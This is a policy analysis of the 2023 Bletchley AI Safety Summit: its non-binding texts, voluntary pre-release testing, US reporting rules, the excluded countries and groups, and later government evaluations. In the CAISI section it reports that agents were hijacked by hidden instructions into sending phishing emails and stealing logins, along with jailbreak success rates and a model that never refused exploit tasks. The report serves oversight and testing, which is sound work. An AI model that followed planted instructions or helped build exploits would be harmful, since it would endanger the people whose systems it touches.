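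The comments that seven executives supplied for the UK Government's announcement of AISI were also cautious. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to working with the institute, and Nick Clegg of Meta hoped to help develop "effective and workable benchmarks". None of the seven mentioned handing over a model. That omission is weak evidence, because the government had presumably asked them to welcome a new institution, not to set out terms. The companies' failure to correct Sunak is also weak evidence, because a company negotiating with a government has little to gain from contradicting the Prime Minister in public.

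People who believe the promise was made also disagree about who made it and when. Sunak named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in June. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, attributes the commitment to Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and dates it to before the summit. Clifford said nine companies made it at the summit. These accounts would probably agree on the names if they were based on a single signed document.

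Most likely, several companies assured British officials in general terms that they would cooperate on testing before release, and left the models, dates and conditions to contracts that the public has not seen. If so, critics in 2024 could fairly say that the companies had failed to meet an expectation they had not corrected, but could not show that any company had broken a written commitment. In a reply under the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, apparently one of its writers reached a similar conclusion, saying that there had probably been a "verbal or handshake agreement" and that the companies had violated its spirit. The writer amended the article to describe the evidence more clearly.

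An informal promise would also leave open what "access" meant. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that, at a minimum, governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public will get it. This means testing a chatbot through its chat window, fine-tuning a model if customers will be able to, and testing the full model if anyone will be able to download it. He said that Britain was not asking for the weights of closed models, and that the companies would not log the testers' questions or use them in later versions.

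This is less than the access British officials described in October, when they wanted outside evaluators to have versions of a model without its safety measures. A tester who has only the public version can learn what an ordinary user can do with it, but must break the safeguards to find out what a determined attacker could do, which uses up some of the time the developer allows for testing before launch.

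In May 2024 the committee asked the government to say which models AISI had tested before release and which it had been unable to access. If any developer had refused access, the MPs wanted ministers to name the company and publish its reasons.

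## Was any of it legally binding?

Neither the Declaration nor the testing statement created a legal obligation for any government or company. A US executive order from the same week did have legal force. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and it required developers to report their largest training runs to the US government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

### How lawyers recognise a treaty

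The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever the states call it. Britain uses this definition, according to *Treaties*, the development minister's written answer to a House of Lords question (Chapman, 2026).

Most joint texts meet most of this test, because governments agree them in writing. It is harder to tell whether a text is "governed by international law", because that depends on what the governments intended. The Liberal Democrat peer Purvis (2022), in *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate*, quoted the Foreign Office's guidance. It says a treaty differs from a memorandum of understanding, the usual British form for a non-binding arrangement, in having "an intention to create legally binding obligations". The guidance does not allow for a hybrid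 of the two.

Governments do not always state whether they intend an agreement to be legally binding. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting conclusions on how to identify that intention, and provisionally adopted the first five in 2026. Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that when the intention is unstated, lawyers should weigh all the signs together, including how the participants behaved afterwards. What an agreement is called does not decide whether it is binding. In *Somalia v. Kenya*, one of Fife's examples, the International Court of Justice held in 2017 that a memorandum of understanding on the two countries' sea border was a treaty.

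### The British drafting marks

British officials choose different words depending on whether they intend a text to be legally binding. Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the Foreign Office, compares the vocabulary of treaties with that of non-binding texts in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*. The table applies his main distinctions to the two Bletchley texts.

| Mark | Treaty | Non-binding text | The Declaration | The testing statement |
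|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name for those taking part | Parties | Participants | "Countries" | "Participants" |
| Verbs | Shall, agree, undertake | Will, decide, intend | Affirm, resolve, encourage | Acknowledge, plan, "will plan to" |
| Start | Enters into force | Comes into effect | No clause | No clause |
| Disputes | Possibly binding arbitration | Consultation or negotiation | No clause | No clause |
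| Ending | Formal phrases such as "done at" | A simple signature block | A list of the countries "represented" | No signatures |
| Legal status | Usually clear from the wording | Often an express statement that the text is not binding | No statement | No statement |

Neither text has any of the marks of a treaty listed in the table. Even where the governments "resolve" in the Declaration to do something, their aims are so general that a court would struggle to say what would break the promise. The UK government later recorded that New Zealand had joined the "commitment" to the Declaration. Hill recommends the word "commitments" in place of "obligations".

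The Declaration does not say that it creates no rights or obligations under international law. The governments could have removed any doubt by adding such a sentence, but its absence does not make the text binding. Santalova reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that the International Law Commission discussed whether a text can be inferred to be binding because it lacks such a sentence, and that its members warned against that inference.

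The testing statement is even further from being a treaty, because the UK issued it as chair to record a session. Such records can occasionally be binding. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice treated the minutes of a meeting as an international agreement because the foreign ministers had signed them and they listed commitments both states had accepted. Nobody signed the testing statement, and its main undertakings are plans. A government that planned to share test results and later dropped the plan could argue that it had complied with the text.

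The ten companies could not have become parties to a treaty, since the Vienna Convention covers only agreements between states. The International Court of Justice held in 1952 that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was not a treaty. At most, the testing statement could have contained a treaty among the governments alone.

### What a treaty would have changed

If a government ignores the Declaration, others can complain or stop cooperating, but they have no legal claim. Breaking a treaty, by contrast, violates international law. Other parties can demand that the government stop and make amends, and can sometimes suspend their own obligations in response. They can take it to court only if it has accepted the court's jurisdiction, so even a treaty on testing might never have come before a judge.

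Treaties also get more scrutiny from Parliament. British ministers normally have to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it. They have no duty to notify Parliament of a non-binding instrument, according to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure. In this case, ministers published both texts immediately and reported to MPs within a week. The companies' assurances about access, which would have been more useful to Parliament, stayed private.

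Ministers' loose use of "agreement" after the summit had a precedent. In 2022 Britain and Rwanda signed a memorandum, expressly not binding in international law, on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda. Purvis complained that the Home Secretary had called it a "legal agreement", when official guidance tells drafters to avoid even the word "agree". The House of Lords International Agreements Committee concluded in *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Rwanda* (2022) that nobody could enforce the memorandum's safeguards for the people transferred. The two governments later made a treaty on the same subject and went to arbitration under it.

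### Could anyone enforce the companies' promises?

Companies gave access to their models for testing voluntarily, but this was not clear at first. On the summit's last day, the British technology site UKTN reported in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. The Greek technology site Infocom reported the next day that access was voluntary.

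A document's title matters as little in English contract law as it does in treaty law. The University of Cambridge's staff guide, *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*, warns that any document creates a contract if it contains an offer, an acceptance and an intention to create legal relations. Courts also require that each side give something of value and that the terms be definite enough to enforce.

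The testing statement does not meet the requirements for a contract. It contains no offer by a company, and it does not specify a model, date, tester or price, so a judge would not know what to order. Britain would also struggle to sue on the grounds that it built AISI in reliance on the companies' word, because English law generally allows reliance on a promise as a defence, not as the basis of a claim.

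The detailed access agreements, which Clifford said were still under negotiation a week after the summit, could be ordinary contracts if the two sides intended them to have legal effect. They could then include enforceable terms on confidentiality or the length of access. But generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the public, or a government such as Kenya's, could not have sued a company for breaking its agreement with Britain.

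Consumer protection law creates a greater legal risk for a company that makes a false public claim about testing. In November 2023, Britain's Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008 prohibited misleading claims that were likely to affect a consumer's decision to buy. They also covered companies that broke a code of conduct they claimed to follow, but only if the commitment was firm and verifiable. Parliament replaced the regulations with provisions of a 2024 Act that took effect in April 2025. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and has done so against companies that broke their published privacy policies.

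If a developer advertised that AISI examines every model before launch, then released one AISI had never seen, a regulator could plausibly call the advertisement misleading, because some customers might have chosen the product for that reason. A developer that merely took part in the session at Bletchley Park made no such specific claim to its customers. The usual remedies are also a poor substitute for testing. A regulator could punish the false claim or make the company withdraw it, but the company could then launch untested models as long as it didn't claim AISI had examined them. Consumer law could even discourage companies from making precise promises.

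In 2023 no British law required developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. In the testing statement, the UK government gave AISI several tasks, such as helping other countries develop their own capability, but no powers. AISI was part of the science and technology department, and Parliament had passed no Act to establish it. A department can make requests and sign contracts, but it generally needs legislation to compel a private company to act.

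AISI had no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or impose a penalty. If a company refused access, AISI could report this to ministers, who could criticise the company in public. Under British medicines law, by contrast, a manufacturer needs official authorisation before it sells a new drug, and selling without it is a crime.

Other British regulators had legal powers over some parts of AI. The Information Commissioner, for example, could order a developer to explain how it used personal data. But those powers did not cover checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. According to UKTN, the opposition Labour Party promised during the summit that, if elected, it would require companies to submit new models for independent testing before release.

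### Biden's executive order

The United States had already imposed a narrower duty. In Executive Order 14110, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. The companies had to report:

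- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from theft and sabotage
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and the steps taken to fix those flaws

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

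Until the department wrote its own definitions, the order set these thresholds:

| What triggered a report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, with network links above 100 gigabits per second |

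By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the general threshold of 10²⁶, so the reports would mainly concern the next generation of models. A computing cluster at the separate hardware threshold would need about eleven and a half days at full theoretical capacity to perform that many operations. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one because a much smaller specialised model could be dangerous.

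A company could use these numbers to work out whether it had to report, which it could not do from the Declaration's comparison with "today's most advanced models." But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. As developers find more efficient methods, they can build more capable models without exceeding a fixed limit.

Biden's order had legal force because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully withholds the information can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Prison for an executive was the more serious threat, since a large developer could easily pay the fine. Critics objected that Congress had designed the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software.

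Biden's order required companies to report to the US government, but not to seek its permission before releasing a model. A company could send in alarming test results and launch the model the next day without breaking this part of the order. AISI had no right to see the reports.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A binding instrument can be short-lived, especially if a new president can revoke it alone. Repealing a statute would have required another vote in Congress.

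### Proposals that the participants put off

In the Chair's Summary, the UK government lists several stronger proposals for later sessions. "Multiple participants" suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a "legal or regulatory footing". This would have created a duty with a penalty attached, which the testing statement lacked, but they set no date and did not specify which commitments should become law. Participants did agree on the need for common international safety standards that scientists could measure. Legislators would need such standards to define what counts as passing a required test.

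One suggestion was that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, but only in certain circumstances. This would have reversed the normal position, in which a company may release a model unless a law or a regulator stops it. A model would have had to pass through "gates" before release. Governments could have applied the rule to existing models or only to those above a certain level of capability.

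The main difficulty is deciding what would count as proof that a model is safe. Testers can show that a model helps with a cyber-attack by getting it to do so once, but if they fail, they may only have asked in the wrong way. A workable law would have to specify how much testing is enough.

Participants also discussed government testing early in a training run. Early tests could reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still change course, and before anyone can steal the finished model or misuse it inside the company. This would require much deeper access, because officials would need to examine unfinished models repeatedly over weeks or months, when developers guard their methods most closely. A related idea was to forecast a model's abilities before training begins, but governments and companies would have to develop new tools to do so.

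The list also included limits on how often a machine may "fail or surprise" and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. The UK government did not record who proposed or opposed any of these measures, so readers cannot tell from the summary which countries or companies preferred to wait.

### Do political commitments work anyway?

Governments often make non-binding agreements. The American law professors Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) found in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that such agreements increasingly overshadow treaties in US practice, including for many of the most consequential deals. This suggests that governments find them useful, but not necessarily that they keep them. The professors also point out that non-binding agreements have traditionally been exempt from the domestic rules for binding ones, and that officials have not systematically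 reported them to Congress. This freedom may explain some of their popularity.

Speed is a more respectable advantage of avoiding a treaty. In the debate in which Purvis spoke, a minister defended the Rwanda memorandum by saying that the two governments could quickly adjust its technical details. The argument is stronger for AI, because a testing method written into a treaty in 2023 might have been out of date before enough countries ratified it. Within five months of announcing the summit, Sunak's government had a text that both the United States and China accepted. A treaty would normally have needed the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, which is hard to imagine for frontier AI that autumn.

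A political text can also lead to law. Santalova reports that members of the International Law Commission discussed how non-binding agreements can help lawyers interpret treaties, contribute to customary law or serve as a step towards a treaty. In banking, the 1988 Basel Accord on how much capital banks should hold was not binding, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted its standards. National regulators wrote them into their own rules and could punish a bank that fell short.

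Reputation is the usual explanation for why anyone would keep a promise that no court enforces, but breaking a binding agreement also damages reputation, probably more. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, gives this as a reason for negotiators to choose a binding form, since a breach may harm reputation and provoke retaliation even when enforcement is unlikely. The damage also depends on whether outsiders can recognise a breach. When critics accused the companies in 2024 of breaking a promise, the dispute was largely about whether the companies had made it.

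The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers was also only a political commitment, but it contained detailed numerical limits, and UN inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main ones. In 2018 Trump decided that the deal no longer served American interests and withdrew. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The non-binding form made it easier for Trump to leave, though a treaty might not have survived either, since governments also leave treaties.

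A political commitment was a reasonable choice for the Declaration. Governments could easily acknowledge a risk and support a scientific report, so they had little reason to back out. Testing before release is much harder on developers, because it takes time and requires them to share confidential information. The testing statement had neither the precise limits and inspectors of the Iran deal nor the national regulators behind the Basel standards, so it relied on goodwill for the commitment that companies had the most to gain from breaking.

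## Who was left out?

Most of the world's governments took no part in the summit, and 18 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Declaration are not listed in the testing statement. China's absence from the statement mattered most, because Chinese companies went on to publish some of the most capable open-weight models. The guest list included no trade unions, and three-quarters of the companies and industry bodies on it were not part of the testing agreement.

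### Counting the countries

The Declaration lists 28 of the United Nations' 193 members. The EU also took part in its own right. Even counting the EU states that sent no delegation, 144 countries had no part in the Declaration.

| Text | Countries listed | Countries covered if all 27 EU members count |
|---|---|---|
| The Declaration | 28 | 49 |
| The testing statement | 10 | 34 |

These are the 18 countries that appear in the first text but not in the second:

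- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- Latin America: Brazil and Chile
- South and East Asia: China, India, Indonesia and the Philippines
- The Middle East and Türkiye: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- Europe: Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine

Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain took part in the testing session through the EU. The other 15 countries that signed the declaration had no representative there, so the session included nobody from an African, Latin American or Middle Eastern government. It also left out India and China, where more than a third of the world's people live.

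Leaders could take part remotely. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, joined the second day by video at Sunak's invitation, according to *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The presidents of Brazil and Kenya could have done the same if Sunak had asked them.

The group of countries backing the Declaration has hardly grown. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees on the eve of the summit included New Zealand but not Chile, whereas the Declaration originally listed Chile and left out New Zealand. New Zealand joined in October 2024 and is the only later addition that the British government has recorded in the text. When it joined, its technology minister, Judith Collins, called the Declaration "an important international agreement", according to the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative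 For AI Safety*.

### The quarrel over inviting China

Britain announced the invitation to China in September 2023, during a spying row in Westminster that followed the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. James Cleverly, then Foreign Secretary, defended the decision by arguing that China was one of the leading nations in AI, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023).

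The loudest objection to inviting China came from Sunak's own party. A week before the summit, his predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation (Forrest and Devlin, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, 2023). She asked him to withdraw it, arguing that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything the summit agreed. *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (Chatham House, 2023), published two days before the summit opened, noted that she wanted Britain to work with its allies.

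Sunak answered in his speech of 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*.

Truss's argument is weak against the Declaration, which committed governments to so little that China could hardly have broken it. The argument is stronger against an agreement on testing, where a partner might learn how to misuse a model and withhold information about its own models.

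China accepted but sent only a vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. According to a Politico report cited by TRT World, London had invited President Xi Jinping, a sign that it wanted someone senior. Reuters reported that foreign ministry officials, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent would accompany Wu.

Wu spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November, and his delegation asked for developing countries to have a greater say in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). Wu also called for making AI technology publicly available on open-source terms, according to an article in the South China Morning Post. The US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, appeared on the same stage. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) quotes her as saying that countries could look for global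 solutions "even as nations compete vigorously".

### Did Britain exclude China from the testing session?

Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that China's representatives were not included in the second day of talks, 2 November. On 3 November the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the day before. Britain had not listed him, and he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*.

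The ministry identified the meeting only as ministerial. Sunak's session on testing was one of several meetings that day. Donelan chaired another on next steps, where ministers discussed the planned "State of the Science" report and asked countries to nominate experts to its advisory panel. Since China supported that report, Wu may well have been in her session rather than Sunak's, which would reconcile the Chinese account with the British list of participants.

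British ministers never directly explained why China was missing from the testing statement. Dowden came closest, telling Bloomberg TV on the first day of the summit that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" sessions where like-minded countries worked together. When a journalist asked Sunak why he had not invited China to discuss testing, he replied that it was right to invite China to some parts of the summit, in keeping with a policy of engaging where possible and guarding against risks. He did not dispute that Britain had chosen to exclude China from the discussion.

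Reuters also raised the possibility that Britain wanted to present a united front on a proposal that China did not support, or that protocol kept Wu out because he was junior to the other guests. The Chinese ministry declined to say why it had not agreed to the testing plan, so it is unclear whether anyone had invited it to. The remarks by Dowden and Sunak make it more likely that China was excluded than that it refused.

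Chinese companies were also missing from the session. Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's guest list, but neither appears in the testing statement. The Chinese developers that later became best known abroad for their open-weight models, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), were not on the guest list, and two of them were less than a year old at the time.

### Testing Chinese models after release

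China did not join the testing statement, so the statement never covered Chinese developers. If it had joined, its government would have taken on the home state's role for Chinese models. China has its own rules that developers must follow before release, and a few Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments in Seoul in 2024, but foreign governments have mostly had to wait until Chinese models launched and then test the ones they could get.

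CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published several such evaluations. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan instructs it to study frontier models from China, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. AISI joined CAISI for the most recent evaluation in the table.

| Model | Release | Evaluation published | Main findings |
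|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Behind the best US models, and far easier to hijack or to talk into harmful answers |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | The best Chinese model at its release, but only a modest advance on V3.1; heavily censored in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier; often cheaper to run than a comparable US model |
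| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; helped with every exploit task in the safeguard test |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Far behind leading US models at building exploits, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

In the first evaluation, CAISI measured how easily an attacker could hijack an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The testers hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read during a task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on US frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards), R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious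 requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

The claim that V4 Pro was eight months behind rests on a statistical method borrowed from school exams. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then finds the values that best fit the results and checks when American models reached V4 Pro's ability.

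On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task were more than ten times as high.

DeepSeek's own figures were more flattering, placing V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which also used non-public tests, found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI (2026) said it had committed to its set of tests in advance rather than picking them according to the results. The discrepancy illustrates why external evaluation is useful even when it comes too late to affect a launch.

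The evaluations also serve a political purpose. When CAISI published the first one, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to read the summaries with care, but CAISI has also published findings less favorable to US models. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable US ones, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

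CAISI's report on R1 came out more than eight months after DeepSeek released the model, but its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out only 22 days after that model's release. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission, because it could download the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and run GLM-5.2 on its own servers. An institute in Nairobi with enough computing power could have done the same. Governments outside the testing statement can get the weights of open models, which they can't get for closed American models, but they get them on the same day as the public.

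That is also the main danger. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway. GLM-5.2 had already been available to download for three weeks when CAISI published these findings.

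Kimi K3 is a partial exception to this pattern. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared after Moonshot had launched the model but before it published the weights. K3 scored 32.2% on a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. TechInformed reported that K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

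The comparison is limited because the testers ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, and K3's hosting limited them to a selection of their usual tests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also reported. If the results had been worse, the two governments would have had a short time to warn people before anyone could download the model, but Moonshot had no agreement with either government to delay the release.

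So far, China's absence has done limited harm because Chinese models trail American ones. Testers who examine an American model before release also get an early view of what a Chinese open-weight model may be able to do some months later. In the autumn of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* put the lag at up to nine months, compared with an earlier estimate of three to six. It attributed the longer lag to tighter export controls on chips and new defences against copying American models. Governments can use that time to fix vulnerable software, but the gap may not last.

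Foreign testers may also lose the ability to download Chinese models. Public reports in 2026 suggested that Beijing was considering restrictions on exports of its most advanced models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, fewer dangerous models would circulate freely, but foreign testers would need the developers' cooperation to examine them closely. Britain and China held official talks on AI in Beijing in May 2025 and again in May 2026. After the second round, they agreed to deepen cooperation on AI governance, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). Neither country has announced an arrangement for testing the other's models.

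### Workers and civil society

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 signatories published an open letter criticising it. They wrote that "the communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the summit", according to TRT World, and complained that civil society organisations were too little involved.

The guest list supports part of this complaint. The UK government listed 46 organisations under "academia and civil society", most of them universities, research institutes and think tanks. None was a trade union, although techUK, which represents technology companies, was among the industry guests. Stephanie Hare, writing in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, also noted the absence of groups that work on human rights, children's rights and the environment.

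The list of participants includes the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, two prominent American critics of the industry, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. Hare therefore went too far in calling civil society "noticeably absent". But these groups study AI's effects on workers and communities, and have no mandate to bargain for the people affected.

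Critics had trouble finding out who would attend. In late October, Byline Times (2023) complained that the public had only rumours and a bare programme. The government's list of attendees, in the version updated on 31 October, came too late for omitted groups to do much about their exclusion.

The lawyer and campaigner Cori Crider asked why Sunak had not brought in Britain's own regulators, such as those responsible for data protection and working conditions. Her question points to a problem with the agenda as well as the guest list. A laboratory can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but an inspector or a union representative has to discover that an employer's software is sacking people unfairly.

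The government's defence was that it had consulted people beforehand and wanted a small meeting. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government (2023) said that Donelan had hosted a roundtable with a "cross-section of civil society groups". Clifford had said in early October that the organisers would invite only about 100 people because the venue was small and they wanted a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Neither point explains why the organisers included 40 companies and industry bodies but no union.

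### The companies outside the agreement

Half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Only ten of the 40 appear in the testing statement. The other 30 included several developers of large models, such as Cohere in Canada, Aleph Alpha in Germany, Naver in South Korea and IBM in the United States, as well as Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips developers use for training, was also missing from the agreement.

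Meta and Mistral, which both publish model weights, gave open-source developers some representation. Three other organisations important to open models were on the guest list but not in the session: Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI, and Stability AI, a British company known for its image generator. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi was also left out. Two months earlier, it had released Falcon 180B, one of the largest open-weight models in the world.

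Of those left out, Hugging Face was perhaps the most useful potential partner. It rarely develops frontier models itself, but developers that want to publish weights often do so through its site. An agreement with Hugging Face might have given testers a way to raise concerns about a model whose developer had made no commitments to them. But a developer determined to publish could have put the files elsewhere.

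### Was a small group the right choice?

The best argument for keeping the group small is secrecy, since a government that received detailed test results could pass them to its own hackers. The testing statement had no rules for handling secrets, so the participants already depended on trust. Companies would also have been more reluctant to show testers an unreleased model if a rival power had helped write the terms.

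The membership fits this argument only loosely. Australia and Italy had no frontier developer for the home-state clause to cover, while the United Arab Emirates, which had Falcon, was left out. Israel and the Netherlands have strong technical expertise and close security ties with Washington, but neither had its own seat. Seven of the ten countries belong to the G7, and diplomatic habit probably explains the list better than expertise in testing.

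Opponents of a small group can point out that the people most exposed to a model may live far from its developer. A criminal could use an American model against a hospital in Lagos as easily as one in London. Nigeria might receive advance warning under the result-sharing clause, but it had no say in what counts as a danger or how quickly the warning should come. Participants could have consulted more countries on these questions without showing them confidential results.

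The South China Morning Post article argued for including China in particular. It conceded that Truss might be right about China's record on agreements, but argued that no system of AI rules would succeed without the second-largest investor in the technology. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* was harsher, noting that Yi Zeng was still pleading for cooperation after the governments had agreed the Declaration. He wanted every country to have an institute like Britain's, with a network connecting them.

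These arguments are compatible if different groups do different work. A few trusted governments can handle unreleased models and detailed findings, while a larger group decides what the tests should look for and when to warn others. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* similarly described the summits as one part of a system that already included the G7, the OECD and the UN. Participants in the testing session also seemed to accept the need for a larger group, since they said they would "look to expand their cooperation with further countries".

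### The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

The main attempt to keep that promise was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only one that had not been at the testing session a year earlier. Germany and Italy took part only through the EU, and neither China nor India was a founder.

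The members have worked mainly on testing methods. For the first meeting, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore evaluated the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see whether they would get comparable results. In a second exercise, members tested one model from Mistral and one from Google in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents.

Joint exercises like these are a reasonable way to develop the "shared methodologies" in the testing statement, and they can expose safeguards that work in English but fail in other languages. However, the first two exercises used models that developers had already released, so they gave Kenya no practice testing an unreleased one.

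The network later dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It has since published a list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI, according to NIST. Any government can use the list, but to test models it also needs computing power, trained staff and a developer willing to give it access. Even Britain, which has one of the best-equipped institutes in the world, lost some of its early access for a time in 2026.

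Developing countries have received little else that would help them test models. On the first day of the summit, Britain pledged £38 million for AI projects around the world, starting in Africa. TRT World presented the money as a response to criticism that Britain was looking only at the risks of AI, and the announcement was about using AI rather than testing it. The Seoul summit six months later did not obviously include more of these countries. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating governments, and Rwanda's is the only one from Africa. The list may be incomplete, since it omits New Zealand, which signed a Seoul text that May.

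China has made these countries its own offer, a new organisation called WAICO with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi gave the keynote speech at a conference in the city that promoted it in July 2026. WAICO has 29 founding signatories, one more than the original Declaration had, and none is a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society. It aims to help the Global South with infrastructure and skills, which many governments there need more urgently than early access to American AI models.

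## Did companies let governments test their models before release?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each let a government institute test some of their models before release between early 2024 and August 2026. Testing was voluntary, so a company that gave access to one model could withhold the next. The public record is incomplete because the British government refuses to say which models AISI has seen. The public record contains no case in which a government test delayed a launch.

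### The friction of 2024

On 5 February 2024, three months after the summit, *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced that AISI had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". AISI was testing whether the models made chemical, biological or cyber attacks easier, how they affected their users, whether they could copy themselves or deceive people, and how strong their safeguards were. The report did not name the models or the companies.

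The companies were already impatient, and that week the Financial Times reported that they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault (Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*). People close to the companies said that developers had no legal duty to change or delay a product in response to the tests, and urged AISI to work faster. A government spokesperson said of the companies that, where testers found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching".

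Both questions were fair, because the testing statement had left them open. A company planning a launch needs to know when the testers will finish, and the testers need to know whether the company will wait if they find a serious problem on the last day. The government told the companies what it hoped they would do, but still gave them no timetable or procedure.

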